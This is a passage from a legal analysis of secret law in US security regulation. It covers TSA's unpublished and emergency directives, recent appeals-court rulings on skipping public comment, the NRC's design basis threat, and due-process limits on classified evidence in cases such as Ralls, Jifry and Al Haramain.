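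Sobel and colleagues gave a practical reason not to let TSA draw that line alone. In *Gordon v. FBI* (2004), a federal judge privately read material about the No-Fly list that the government had withheld, some of it as sensitive security information. He called some of the government's claims "frivolous" and found that they covered harmless and widely known facts. In another case, TSA refused to release the titles and texts of five warnings sent to airlines before the September 2001 attacks, even though the official commission on the attacks had already printed that information in its bestselling report. TSA dropped its refusal on appeal. These episodes suggest that the label alone is poor evidence of danger, though they do not show that the identification directive was harmless.

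### A public rule with secret details

Manes would allow some secret rules, because he accepted that a government may need to hide how it carries out a security programme and that publishing its most detailed rules could reveal this. But he counted a rule as secret whenever the general public could not read it, even if Congress, the courts and the companies concerned could. On that definition, a directive given to a pipeline operator but not published is still secret, because voters and outside experts cannot read it.

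His best example is section 215 of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law passed after the attacks of 2001. It let the FBI seek orders for "tangible things" relevant to an investigation. Campaigners feared that agents would use it to see what people borrowed from libraries, and lobbied against that when the law came up for renewal. Since 2006, however, a secret court had interpreted the section to allow bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. The phone companies' orders told them what to hand over, which was all the notice required under the government's theory in *Gilmore*, but the public debate still didn't address the bulk collection of phone records.

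The government usually replies that publishing a rule can reveal the operation it governs. David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, explained in 2014 that intelligence officials had long thought the legal interpretation behind the telephone programme was too bound up with operational facts to release safely. After Snowden's disclosures, the government began publishing the surveillance court's opinions with the sensitive facts blacked out. These releases show that officials could separate much of the law from the facts once they had to. They do not prove that earlier publication would have been harmless, because the leak had already done some of the damage.

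Officials also argue that wrongdoers will use a published rule to evade it. Manes replied that this is true of nearly every rule. Police departments publish their rules on when officers may use force, and courts have publicly ruled that border officers may search laptops, although this information helps careful criminals plan. He would accept the argument only where evasion is especially likely, it would seriously undermine the government's work, and the particular text would help people evade the rule.

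To judge whether a given rule should stay secret, Manes proposed asking five questions:

1. How much does the rule affect people outside the government?
2. Could someone who had read the published law have foreseen it?
3. How much detail has the government made public?
4. How long will the secrecy last?
5. How few people know about the rule, and are any of them outside the executive branch?

The pipeline directive that TSA withheld in July 2021 does fairly well on most of these. It imposed heavy duties on private companies, which counts against secrecy. But TSA announced it, outlined its main requirements and gave it an expiry date, and every operator had a copy. TSA weakened the expiry date by renewing the directive repeatedly, but it eventually published the texts. The pat-down that Chenoweth-Hage refused in 2004 does worse. It affected her body directly, and she could not have foreseen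 it from the published regulation.

### The conditions for secrecy

The first condition in Manes's scheme is that the public must always know that a secret rule exists. He believed that two earlier writers agreed on this. Dakota Rudesill's *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015) examined legislation that Congress enacts in secret and proposed a public notice, or "bell ringer", each time it does so. Elizabeth Goitein's *The New Era of Secret Law*, a 2016 report for the Brennan Center for Justice, proposed something similar for all secret law. It included what Manes considered the fullest list of secret Justice Department legal opinions, which officials across the executive branch treat as binding.

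Such a notice would be a small change for TSA, which already announces its pipeline and rail directives. It would conflict with the government's initial position in *Gilmore*, when it would not say whether a written order existed. Agencies answer some records requests the same way, refusing to confirm or deny that a document exists on the ground that confirming its existence would itself reveal something. That can be a real concern for a covert operation, but it is much less convincing for a rule that clerks tell passengers about at every airport.

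Manes and Goitein also wanted officials to meet a higher standard to keep law secret than to keep ordinary facts secret. At present, an official may classify information if its release "reasonably could be expected" to damage national security. Manes suggested using the test for closing a courtroom, which requires a "substantial probability" of harm and restrictions no wider than necessary. Under that test, TSA would have to explain why a particular passage was dangerous instead of treating every directive as sensitive.

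Finally, Manes wanted Congress to set these limits in a public statute that courts could enforce. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 already does part of this for surveillance. The government must review each significant surveillance court opinion for release, and must publish a summary of the legal interpretation if it cannot release the opinion. Outside lawyers may also take part in important cases and see the secret precedents.

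Manes proposed that, until Congress does the same elsewhere, judges refuse to allow secret law unless a statute clearly authorises it. TSA could reasonably cite its own secrecy statute. That statute does not mention binding rules, so whether it is clear enough depends on the dispute over "information". Congress came closer to clear authorisation in the 2006 law that opened some older sensitive security information to release. According to Burke and colleagues, that law exempted material in a directive that is still in force. The exemption suggests Congress knew current directives were secret and accepted it, although Congress did not say that they could govern passengers.

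### Where the strict and moderate views part

The two views reach nearly the same conclusion about the identification rule. Burke and colleagues would have accepted a redacted directive, and they allowed that extraordinary circumstances might justify more secrecy. Manes would also have wanted the part addressed to passengers published, because it directly affected millions of people and TSA had already revealed its substance.

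The two views differ when publishing the binding requirement would itself be dangerous. A directive might, for example, give pipeline operators 30 days to repair a particular flaw in their control systems. Publishing it on the first day would help attackers find the flaw before it was repaired. Dalglish and Leslie would not accept even a temporary delay, since they wrote that the government cannot embargo the text of the law. On their view, TSA would have to publish at once or ask the operators to act voluntarily. On the moderate view, TSA could announce the directive, describe it in general terms, send the text to the operators and to Congress, and publish the rest after the repairs. The moderate approach is better here because the operators who must act have the text and early publication would mainly help attackers. Nuclear regulation uses a lasting version of this arrangement, with public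 rules and secret annexes.

The moderate view requires someone to hold the government to its commitments. Manes himself warned that officials tend not to keep promises to release secret law later, because they see the risks of disclosure more vividly than its benefits.

The remedies differ too. A person who wins on the strict view does not have to obey the rule until the government publishes it, which is what a company facing a fine would want. A person who wins on the moderate view may get only a fuller description of the rule, which stays in force. Even getting that description can take a long time. The first lawsuit seeking the legal reasoning behind American drone killings began in 2010, and the government released a single opinion only after a second lawsuit and four years of litigation.

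## Whether an agency may skip public comment

Notice and comment gives outsiders a say before a rule binds anyone, unlike a copy of the finished text or a published summary. In August 2025 two federal appeals courts ruled, one day apart, on whether TSA could skip it. The court in Chicago let TSA impose cybersecurity measures on railways without asking for comments. The D.C. Circuit, in Washington, struck down a rule on screening airport workers because TSA had shown the draft only to airports. In January 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld cybersecurity measures for airports that TSA had adopted on an emergency basis. The three results do not contradict each other, because TSA relied on a different legal basis each time and the challengers raised different objections.

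### Exceptions in the Administrative Procedure Act

The APA's rulemaking procedure does not apply to the extent that a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function of the United States. An agency using this exception does not have to show urgency. In *Rajah v. Mukasey* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York applied it to a programme, introduced after the September 11 attacks, that required men from certain countries, nearly all majority-Muslim, to register with the immigration authorities. The judges thought a public debate about why the government distrusted visitors from a particular country could reveal foreign intelligence, damage relations with that country and delay defences against an attack.

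The foreign affairs exception fits TSA's directives poorly. They regulate pipelines, railways and airports inside the United States, and if the threat of foreign hackers were enough to make network security a matter of foreign affairs, almost any cybersecurity rule would qualify. TSA won its two recent victories on other grounds.

The good cause exception is more useful to a security agency, but the agency must include its finding of good cause in the rule, with brief reasons. *Jifry v. FAA* (2004) concerned rules that TSA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in January 2003 without first taking public comment. The rules required the FAA to revoke a pilot's American licence if TSA notified it that the pilot posed a security threat, and two Saudi pilots lost their licences this way. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the agencies had good cause because they were trying to prevent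 a possible imminent hazard to aircraft and people, at a time when it was reasonable to fear further terrorist attacks. The agencies issued the rules sixteen months after the September 2001 attacks, so the exception evidently extends beyond the first weeks of a crisis. The pilots also lost a due-process claim over evidence they had not seen.

Other agencies have had less success claiming good cause. In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), the same court rejected the Federal Communications Commission's claim. The commission had rushed to change the rules for captioned telephone calls because it feared that the fund paying for them would run out of money. The judges did not defer to the agency on whether good cause existed, and they found too little evidence of a financial emergency.

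TSA has also argued that a measure was not the kind of rule that requires public comment. In *EPIC v. DHS* (2011), the Electronic Privacy Information Center challenged TSA's decision to make body scanners a main method of screening airline passengers. TSA described the decision as internal procedure, an interpretation of existing law or a statement of policy, all of which the APA exempts from public comment. The D.C. Circuit rejected all three arguments. Passengers already had to go through a checkpoint, but the court found that a scanner that produced an image of the unclothed body intruded on their privacy in a way that a metal detector did not. It reasoned that an agency could not adopt a broad rule requiring passengers to accept screening and then impose any new kind of search as an interpretation of that rule.

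The privacy group won on procedure, but the judges left the scanners in use because removing them would have disrupted airport security. They told TSA to act promptly. TSA kept screening passengers with the scanners while it published a proposal in March 2013, received more than 5,000 comments and issued a final rule in March 2016, more than four and a half years after the ruling.

### A cyber threat as a lasting emergency

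TSA does not need the APA's good cause exception in an emergency, because section 114(l)(2) already exempts from public comment any directive that the Administrator "determines" must be issued immediately. TSA used this power in October 2022 to issue a one-year directive on railway cybersecurity. TSA (2022) said that the industry and other federal agencies had given extensive input on the directive. Such consultation can improve a directive, but TSA chooses whom to consult and does not have to respond to them publicly.

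TSA has issued a new version each year since. The directives require the most important railways to separate their networks, monitor them continuously, install security updates on time and submit plans to TSA. In its October 2023 renewals, TSA (2023) added a requirement in companion directives that railways test at least two objectives of their incident response plans every year.

Two American subsidiaries of Canadian National Railway, suing together as CN, challenged the May 2024 version, the July correction that replaced it, and the May 2025 renewal. CN's *Opening Brief for Petitioners* (2024) argued under the heading "A Threat Is Not An Emergency" that TSA was running an indefinite regulatory programme. It defined an emergency as a definite and unforeseen event that needs an immediate response, such as a fire, flood or earthquake. Foreign hackers had been attacking American companies for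 years, so the brief argued that TSA could have planned ahead and asked for comments.

On 21 August 2025 the Chicago court ruled against CN in *Grand Trunk*. Judge Thomas Kirsch acknowledged that the company's definition had intuitive appeal, but he read section 114(l)(2) as itself setting the standard for an emergency and leaving TSA wide discretion to decide when immediate action is necessary.

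Kirsch supported this reading by citing other long emergencies. The COVID-19 national emergency lasted three years, the one declared after the September 2001 attacks was still in force, and one concerning Iran dated from 1979. Six national emergencies had lasted more than 25 years. These examples show that American law tolerates long emergencies, but they are less relevant to public comment. Declaring a national emergency gives a president access to powers in other statutes, whereas the test in section 114(l)(2) is whether a directive "must be issued immediately". A threat can remain serious for 20 years and still leave an agency time to spend three months on comments.

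His point about changing intelligence is more persuasive. The judges noted that TSA had not relied on the same stale information since 2022. The intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment, which TSA cited in the latest directive, described Chinese efforts to gain access to American infrastructure for use in a future crisis. A January 2025 Federal Register notice about the rail directives quoted a warning that attackers had begun testing malware developed with artificial intelligence against targets including railways. If new intelligence reveals a way into railway networks, TSA may have to close it at once, even in the third year of a programme. But this argument best supports the parts of a directive that change. The court found the May 2025 directive substantively identical to the one it replaced, so TSA had known for ten months what it would probably require.

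The judges were also reassured that the executive branch's oversight board had repeatedly ratified the directives. They had no public record that the board had ratified the May 2025 version, although the 90-day limit had passed on 1 August. They presumed that it had, because neither side had said otherwise and earlier notices had appeared late.

Much of the ruling rests on deference to the executive in matters of national security. Bott (2025), in *7th Circ. Judges Ask TSA Who Gets To Define 'Emergency'*, reported that a judge asked at the hearing how far the court should defer to TSA's definition of an emergency. The opinion does not mention *Loper Bright*, the 2024 case in which the Supreme Court told courts to interpret statutes for themselves. The ruling can be reconciled with *Loper Bright* because Congress can give an agency discretion, and the word "determines" in a statute often does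 that. A railway therefore has a harder task than the company in *Sorenson*, which could ask the judges to review the claimed emergency afresh.

CN also lost its argument about costs. Section 114(l)(3) requires the Administrator to consider whether the costs of a "regulation" are excessive compared with the security it provides. Because the provision on emergencies refers to "a regulation or security directive", the court concluded that Congress had deliberately left directives out of the cost requirement. The textual argument is strong, but it has an odd result. TSA must weigh costs for its proposed permanent rule, which it expects to cost freight railways about $100 million a year, but it may impose many of the same measures by directive without doing so. TSA therefore has less reason to finish the permanent rule.

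The court rejected CN's remaining arguments more quickly. It held that TSA's responsibility for security "in all modes of transportation" includes railway cybersecurity, and that the directives were not arbitrary because they covered only railways critical to the economy or to military transport. The court had already found that TSA could skip public comment and a cost-benefit analysis, so it did not require the agency to explain why it had skipped them.

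### A draft for airports only

The next day's decision concerned airport workers who could enter secured areas without a physical search. TSA feared that criminals or terrorists might use these workers to get weapons onto aircraft. In October 2020 it proposed that large airports randomly search them and buy equipment to detect explosives. It sent the proposal only to airport operators and gave them 60 days to comment.

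According to the D.C. Circuit's *City of Billings v. Transportation Security Administration* (2025), 170 operators, as well as trade groups, submitted comments, and nearly all raised concerns. Many operators thought TSA should do the screening itself. An airport trade association objected to the cost so soon after the pandemic and to the lack of public comment. TSA adopted the rule in April 2023 with few substantive changes, although it clarified that airports could use touch-free technology to screen workers. The trade association and cities that run airports then asked the court to set the rule aside.

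TSA relied on its own regulation, which lets it amend an airport's security programme after consulting that airport, and did not claim good cause or any other APA exception. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan answered that an agency cannot use its own regulation to avoid an act of Congress. The worker-screening rule was plainly a legislative rule because it imposed new duties on airports across the country and TSA could enforce them with civil penalties. He left open whether the same procedure would be enough for a change at a single airport.

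TSA also argued that public comment would have achieved little, because the rule mainly affected airports and TSA could, and probably would, have refused to disclose its plans to anyone else. The court rejected this argument because comment is partly meant to find out whom a rule affects. The workers who would be searched were obviously affected, and they might have pointed out practical problems that the airports had missed or did not care about.

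This part of the ruling prevents an agency that issues secret directives from using its power to withhold details as a general excuse for consulting no one. But the judges did not say how much of the draft TSA would have had to publish. A worker could comment usefully on the method and frequency of searches without knowing which doors an airport would watch on a given day. Commenting would be much harder if TSA announced only that it planned new measures against insider threats.

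The D.C. Circuit vacated the rule but withheld its mandate, the formal order that puts a ruling into effect. The rule therefore stays in force until TSA adopts a new one through the proper procedure or tells the court that it no longer needs one. Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed* described the remedy as unusual, because the court neither ended the rule at once nor sent it back without vacating it, which is what it did in the body-scanner case. This remedy puts more pressure on TSA than the earlier one did, because TSA must report its progress to the court every 60 days, but the airports that won the case must still follow the rule in the meantime.

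In practice, the airports got some relief. AAAE's *TSA Suspends EDSE Requirement for Aviation Worker Screening* (2025), an alert from an association of airport executives, reported in October that TSA would write a new rule. Airports had to keep up the screening they were already doing in August, but they could postpone the explosives-detection equipment they would otherwise have needed from April 2026. According to AAAE's *Summary of TSA's July Conference Call for Airport Stakeholders* (2026), TSA was still working on the proposal in July 2026, which it had told the court was one of its highest regulatory priorities for the year.

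TSA has continued to consult airports in private. Cozen O'Connor's *Behind Closed Doors No More*, a law firm's commentary, expected the ruling to curb TSA's habit of proposing amendments largely out of public view. Yet AAAE's *TSA Issues Two Proposed National Amendments for Notice and Comment* (2025) reported that in December 2025 TSA posted two more national amendments for comment on a web board for airports. One would require applicants for airport badges to consent to a check of their social security numbers. The other would extend to certain airlines the rules for staff who handle badges. Both would partly convert existing security directives into permanent requirements, and AAAE welcomed the chance to comment. The amendments look vulnerable under *City of Billings*, at least where they create new duties, because badge applicants cannot see the web board, just as the workers could not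 in 2020.

### An emergency after a withdrawn proposal

TSA proposed cybersecurity measures for large airports in August 2022. It received hundreds of comments from the industry and others, and in November it withdrew the proposal for further discussion. On 7 March 2023 it issued an emergency amendment that contained most of the same measures. Airports had 30 days from the amendment's effective date to list their critical systems and 90 days to submit a plan for protecting them.

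The board that runs the airport in Spokane, Washington, challenged the amendment. In the D.C. Circuit's *Spokane Airport Board v. Transportation Security Administration* (2026), Judge Neomi Rao wrote for a unanimous panel that TSA's broad power over aviation security includes protection against cyberattacks. Congress had also specifically told TSA to review the threat cyberattacks pose to air travel. Spokane pointed out that TSA's regulation on airport security programmes does not list cybersecurity plans. The judges replied that the list is not complete, because the regulations define "includes" to mean "includes but is not limited to".

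Spokane also called the amendment unreasonable. It objected to the cost and the short deadlines, and warned that a collection of cybersecurity plans from many airports would attract hackers. It also objected that TSA could declare a system critical against the airport's judgement, and that an airport might need permission to improve its own defences. The judges accepted TSA's answers that it had safeguards for the data it collected, that it needed the power to designate systems so that airports did not leave gaps, and that airports could make improvements without approval if these did not conflict with their existing programmes.

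TSA had already heard from the industry about the amendment, so its demands were not wholly unfamiliar to the airports. But TSA had published a draft in August, withdrawn it in November and issued much the same text in March, so its claim that there was no time for comments needs explaining. A worsening threat over the winter might have explained it. The court did not have to examine that possibility, because Spokane had not asked it to decide whether the APA required another round of comments.

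### How the three results fit together

The rulings differ most in the legal basis on which TSA did without public comment.

| | *Grand Trunk* | *City of Billings* | *Spokane* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measure** | Railway cybersecurity directives | Searches of airport workers | Airport cybersecurity amendment |
| **Basis for skipping public comment** | Emergency power in section 114(l)(2) | TSA regulation on ordinary amendments | TSA regulation on emergency amendments |
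| **Emergency finding** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Objection to the lack of public comment** | Raised and rejected | Raised and accepted | No APA objection before the court |
| **Result** | Directives upheld | Rule vacated, but in force for now | Amendment upheld |

*Grand Trunk* and *City of Billings* are easy to reconcile because TSA invoked Congress's exemption for emergencies for the railways but not for the airport workers. TSA would have struggled to invoke it for the workers, because two and a half years passed between its proposal and the final rule. Even if it had succeeded, the rule would have needed the oversight board's ratification to stay in force for more than 90 days.

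*Spokane* is a closer case. TSA again relied on one of its own regulations, which the court did not allow in *City of Billings*, and Srinivasan sat on both panels. The regulation on emergency amendments requires a finding that immediate action is necessary, which might also amount to good cause under the APA, but no one asked the judges to decide that. Spokane argued that TSA could have acted only under section 114(l)(2), which would have required ratification, but it could not make that argument in court because it had not first made it to TSA. A later airport that objects in time could still argue that an emergency amendment needs either the board's approval or a proper finding of good cause.

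A company that receives a directive needs to know which power the agency used, because that affects whether it can object that the public had no chance to comment. The objection is strong against a lasting, industry-wide rule for which the agency has claimed no exception, but weak if Congress has expressly removed the comment requirement for that directive.

### Public comment on a rule with secret details

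An agency can take comments on a security rule without publishing all of it, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power plants, has done. The Commission requires each plant to be able to defend itself against a hypothetical group of attackers. This standard, known as the design basis threat, determines how many guards a plant needs and how strong its barriers must be, details that would also help someone planning an attack.

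In April 2003 the commission raised the standard by sending orders to plant operators, without asking for public comment. It withheld the specifics as safeguards information, a protected category for nuclear security that resembles Sensitive Security Information. Two years later Congress told the commission to revise the standard within 18 months through a rulemaking with public comment. The commission proposed a rule in November 2005 and published the final version in March 2007.

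The public rule describes attackers who are well trained, willing to kill or die, able to strike at several points at once and possibly helped by an insider. It also covers cyberattacks and bombs carried by land vehicles or boats. The exact size of the attacking force, its weapons and the power of its bombs are in guidance that only authorised people with a need to know can see.

The public text was detailed enough for people to challenge. Campaigners wanted plants to prepare for an attack from the air, and one group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, had suggested surrounding reactors with shields of steel beams and cables. The commission refused, explaining that other parts of the government were responsible for stopping hostile aircraft and that plants should concentrate on limiting the damage from a crash. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and others challenged the refusal in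 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that had ruled against Gilmore. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the judges upheld the refusal as reasonable. Although they lost, the challengers had received a public explanation that they could contest in court without knowing how many attackers the commission had in mind.

Public comment also guards against an agency listening only to the companies it regulates. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the commission had removed some weapons from its staff's draft of the 2003 standard after the nuclear industry objected. The office warned that this made the standard appear to be based on what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against rather than on the threat. Public comment could not fully solve that problem because outsiders still could not see the list of weapons, but they could ask whether cost had influenced the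 standard and demand an answer. When TSA consulted only airports about worker screening, it heard only from parties with a similar interest in avoiding the cost.

A published rule can contain too little detail for useful public comment. After *EPIC*, TSA proposed a rule that said little more than that passenger screening may include body scanners, and it kept the detailed procedures secret. The nuclear rule is more detailed. An agency following that model would publish who must comply, what kinds of protection they need and roughly what threat they face, but would withhold numbers or locations that would help an attacker. Employees of the regulated companies with security clearances could comment separately on the withheld details.

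### Emergencies with no end date

The rail industry accepts that TSA may sometimes act before taking public comment. Two associations, one for short-line and regional railways and one for American railways generally, supported CN in court. Railway Age's *ASLRRA, AAR File Amicus Brief in Support of Railroads Suit Against TSA* reported their objection that TSA had used its emergency power to regulate railway cybersecurity for several years without showing circumstances that would justify "continuous renewal". They wanted the right to take part in making the rules.

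Nine states agreed. The South Carolina Attorney General's *Brief of Amici Curiae South Carolina, Georgia, Idaho, Kansas, Louisiana, Montana* (2024) argued that TSA had imposed new duties by memorandum and that emergency powers are only for actual emergencies. It cited *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), in which the Seventh Circuit refused to let the department set a minimum height for fences around dangerous animals without public comment. The comparison establishes that the rail directive is a legislative rule, but it doesn't settle the case, because section 114(l)(2) covers binding regulations as well as directives, while no emergency statute excused the fence rule from comment.

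The states had a stronger argument that TSA's belated proposal for a permanent rule did not cure the problem. TSA first sought views on such a rule in November 2022, a month after the original rail directive, but did not publish the proposal itself, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), until two years later. The comment period lasted 90 days, so TSA could have held one between any two annual renewals.

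Letting the directives expire after the first year, however, would have been risky, because railways would have had no binding federal requirement to take these measures while TSA worked on the permanent rule. The nuclear commission needed almost four years to replace its 2003 orders with a public rule, even with a deadline from Congress. Critics of long emergencies therefore need a way to keep basic protections in place during the delay.

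TSA could issue a directive immediately, invite comments while it is in force and answer them before renewing it. Agencies that claim good cause often do something similar with interim rules. The railway directive is public, so secrecy would not prevent this. TSA already makes changes in response to the companies. In the memorandum attached to *Security Directive 1580/82-2022-01C* (2024), it attributes the July 2024 correction to industry feedback. A formal comment period would give railway workers, freight customers and independent security experts the same opportunity, and would leave a record that a court could review.

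*Grand Trunk* does not require TSA to do this, but the judges agreed that directives are probably the wrong way to run an elaborate compliance programme permanently. They took the close of the comment period in February 2025 as a sign that a permanent rule was near. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) reported in June 2026 that TSA had still not finished the rule, which would cover about 293 railway, pipeline, transit and bus operators and cost an estimated $2.14 billion over ten years. It added that President Trump's orders to reduce regulation could delay the rule further or narrow it. Between 2021 and June 2026, TSA issued more than 20 cybersecurity directives to the pipeline and rail industries.

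The main rail directive still applied to 73 operators in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *TSA Seeks Feedback on Bus and Train Cyber Security Reporting* (2026), a summary of an official notice. TSA was seeking public comments at the time, but only on the paperwork involved in collecting cybersecurity information. If TSA keeps renewing the directive without completing the permanent rule, a future challenger will have better evidence than CN had that the agency is using its emergency procedure routinely. The Chicago court set no date after which such a renewal would be unlawful.

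## Whether a court may rely on evidence the bound party cannot see

A company that had no chance to comment on an order can still argue in court that the agency got its facts wrong. To do that, it needs to know what facts the agency relied on, and in security cases the government often classifies the important ones. American courts have settled that if an order takes a company's property, the government must let the company see and answer the unclassified evidence, but may show the classified evidence to the judges alone. Courts disagree about how much the government must do to compensate for that secrecy. In recent cases about companies, they have mostly avoided deciding whether classified evidence can justify an order that the unclassified evidence does not support.

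### The Oregon wind farms

In March 2012, the Ralls Corporation bought four American companies set up to develop wind farms in north-central Oregon, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014). Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese nationals who held senior positions at a Chinese manufacturer. One site was close to a Navy base used for drone training, according to the legal newsletter Project Finance.

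Ralls bought the companies before notifying the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of executive-branch officials who review foreign purchases for security risks. CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop building and restricted its access to the sites. On 28 September 2012, President Barack Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

Ralls sued. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed its due-process claim, holding that Ralls had lost nothing the Constitution protects and had received enough process anyway. Ralls appealed, represented by Paul Clement, who as Solicitor General had defended the secrecy of the airline identification rule against Gilmore.

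The D.C. Circuit reversed in July 2014. It first had to decide whether it could hear the claim, because the statute bars judicial review of the president's decision to block a purchase. Henderson and her colleagues found no clear sign that Congress had also meant to bar review of the procedure leading up to that decision. They could therefore rule on whether Ralls should have seen the evidence without ruling on whether turbines near a Navy base were dangerous. They also disagreed with Jackson about Ralls's property rights. Under state law Ralls had owned the four companies outright since the purchase, and it did not give up its rights by skipping the advance review. The federal government cannot remove property from constitutional protection by warning owners that it may take the property later.

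Due process therefore required the government, at a minimum, to tell Ralls what action it was taking, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Ralls had met CFIUS officials and sent them arguments, but it could not address the officials' actual concerns because it had not seen the evidence. The judges called this a "clear constitutional violation". The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2014) described the ruling as the first to require the government to disclose any of its evidence in such a review.

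Ralls's victory was limited. The court did not give it access to classified evidence, and the president could have considered its reply and ordered the sale again, without any court being able to review the merits of that decision. The two sides settled in 2015, so the case did not establish how much an owner can achieve by replying to the unclassified evidence alone. But an owner who learns that officials are worried about one row of turbines can offer to move them, which it could not do if it knew only that the purchase was considered a threat.

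*Ralls* also helps only a party that has lost something the Constitution protects. In August 2026 the same court held that the Chinese drone maker DJI had suffered no such loss. The Defense Department had put DJI on its public list of "Chinese military companies" three times without advance notice. DJI had lost two large American customers, and several states had barred their agencies from using its drones (Garcia, 2026, *SZ DJI Technology Co. v. United States Department of Defense*). But damage to reputation counts only if it largely shuts a company out of its business, and DJI was still the market leader. DJI had not argued on appeal that automatic exclusion from defence contracts was a loss in itself. A pipeline operator facing a fine or a forced shutdown is closer to Ralls's position because it could lose money or the use of property it already has.

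### Weighing the factors for two pilots

*Ralls* did not require the government to disclose the classified evidence in the file. Ten years earlier, in *Jifry*, the same court had allowed the government to revoke two pilots' licences on evidence that was almost entirely classified.

The government first moved to revoke the licences of the two Saudi pilots, Tarek Jifry and Maan Zarie, in August 2002, and they appealed. In January 2003 an administrative judge ordered TSA and the FAA to list the documents they were withholding and to let the pilots' lawyers question key witnesses by mid-February. A week later the FAA dropped the cases, the two agencies issued their new rules without public comment, and TSA served fresh notices on both men. Under the new rules the administrative judge considered only whether TSA had told the pilots in writing that they were a threat, which it had.

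TSA sent the pilots the releasable part of its file, which did not include the factual basis for its decision. They replied that they were not a threat and could not rebut allegations they had not seen. The D.C. Circuit judges read the intelligence reports in private and thought the basis for TSA's conclusion was "obvious", as Rogers (2004) wrote in *Jifry v. Federal Aviation Administration*.

The court then applied the three *Mathews* factors, starting with the private interest. The pilots wanted to keep their American licences to fly foreign aircraft outside the United States, and neither had flown to the country for Saudi Arabian Airlines in years. Judge Judith Rogers thought this interest was far less significant than the government's.

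The second factor is the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards. Rogers did not estimate the risk. She wrote that, "whatever" it was, the pilots had been able to reply in writing, a senior official had reviewed the whole record afresh, and judges had read the classified reports. These steps can catch some errors. A judge can check whether TSA has described the reports accurately and whether they contain enough evidence to support a revocation. But a judge is much less likely to notice that an informant has confused two men, or that a suspicious meeting had an innocent purpose, because the person who could explain has not seen the accusation. After the hearing, the pilots sent the court further information. Rogers refused to consider it because the court could review only the record TSA had when it made its decision. She added that the pilots had known the information since 2001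 and could still give it to TSA. But they may not have realised earlier that it was relevant.

The third factor is the government's interest, which was to stop terrorists from using civil aircraft as weapons. No interest is weightier, and Rogers thought that other safeguards might be impracticable. Because the opposing interest was so weak by comparison, the result did not depend on the second factor.

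A court could strike the balance differently for a company. The company may have much more at stake, and an order to install security software may address a less immediate danger than a hijacked aircraft. Rogers also assumed without deciding that two foreigners living abroad had due-process rights, whereas an American company plainly has them.

### Summaries and cleared lawyers

In 2011 the Ninth Circuit examined the second factor more closely. The Treasury Department had frozen all the assets of an Oregon charity, the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, in February 2004 and later designated it a supporter of terrorism. The charity asked the department to reconsider, got no answer and sued, according to Willamette Law Online's *Al Haramain Islamic v. U.S. Dept of Treasury* (2011).

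The judges agreed that the department could use classified evidence, but they held that it also had to try to reduce the harm this did to the charity's defence, and it had not tried. They suggested that it could have written an unclassified summary of the evidence or let a lawyer with a security clearance read it on the charity's behalf. The judges saw little danger in either, since a proper summary contains no secrets and the government has already vetted a cleared lawyer. The department could still show that neither was workable in a particular case.

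The Ninth Circuit applied the *Mathews* test better than Rogers did in *Jifry*, because it considered particular safeguards and their risks, while Rogers discussed safeguards only in general terms. The Ninth Circuit also had a weightier private interest to consider, because freezing all of a charity's assets closes it down.

Yet the charity remained on the list. The judges found substantial evidence for two of the department's three reasons, according to Georgetown Law's *al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Dep't of Treasury*. They concluded that the lack of mitigation and the department's failure to give proper notice of its reasons were harmless, because better procedure would not have changed the outcome. The charity did better on a separate claim that the department needed a warrant to freeze its assets, and the judges sent that claim back to the trial court to consider a remedy.

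The harmlessness finding is the weak part of the decision. The judges had read the secret evidence without hearing how the charity would have responded if it had known what it had to answer. They may have been right that no response could have helped. But if courts usually reach that conclusion, an agency risks little by not writing a summary.

A summary of secret evidence can help a person respond to it if the summary is specific. The government now offers summaries to American citizens and permanent residents on the No-Fly list. One man, Tarhuni, learned from his that officials were concerned about the purpose of his travel to Libya in 2011 and 2012. He described in detail what he had done there, and the government took him off the list. *Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration*, an April 2026 D.C. Circuit decision available on FindLaw, describes a vaguer summary given to Saad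 bin Khalid, an American citizen. It mentioned his "association with a known terrorist organization" and doubts about how candid he had been in an FBI interview in 2012, when he was a teenager. He could do little but deny the association and say that he had told the truth as he remembered it. He guessed that the accusation came from his estranged mother. The judges read the sealed record, found nothing improper in it and ruled against him.

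The Ninth Circuit has not extended *Al Haramain* very far. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), it rejected due-process claims by people on the No Fly List.

### Judges who say they relied only on the public record

In cases brought by companies, judges have often received classified evidence and then said that they did not use it. The D.C. Circuit did this in December 2022, when it upheld a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) order revoking the authority of China Telecom's American subsidiary to carry calls and data in the United States. The FCC issued the order because the Chinese government could use the company for spying or sabotage, and part of its evidence came from secret surveillance. Edwards (2022) wrote in *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* that the court had given the classified record "no consideration or weight".

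The court could easily decide the case without the classified evidence. China Telecom did not dispute that the Chinese state ultimately owned it, or that its equipment could divert American traffic through China. It had filed written replies of 72 and 62 pages to the public case against it. The FCC had insisted throughout that the unclassified evidence was enough on its own to support its order.

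Courts in three later cases also ruled without relying on classified evidence. In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided in January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American distribution. The justices said in a footnote that they had relied on the public record, without reference to the classified evidence the government had filed. The judges in *Grand Trunk* relied only on what TSA had printed in its railway directives. The judges in *Spokane* said they had read the classified material on threats to aviation, but they based their opinion on public sources.

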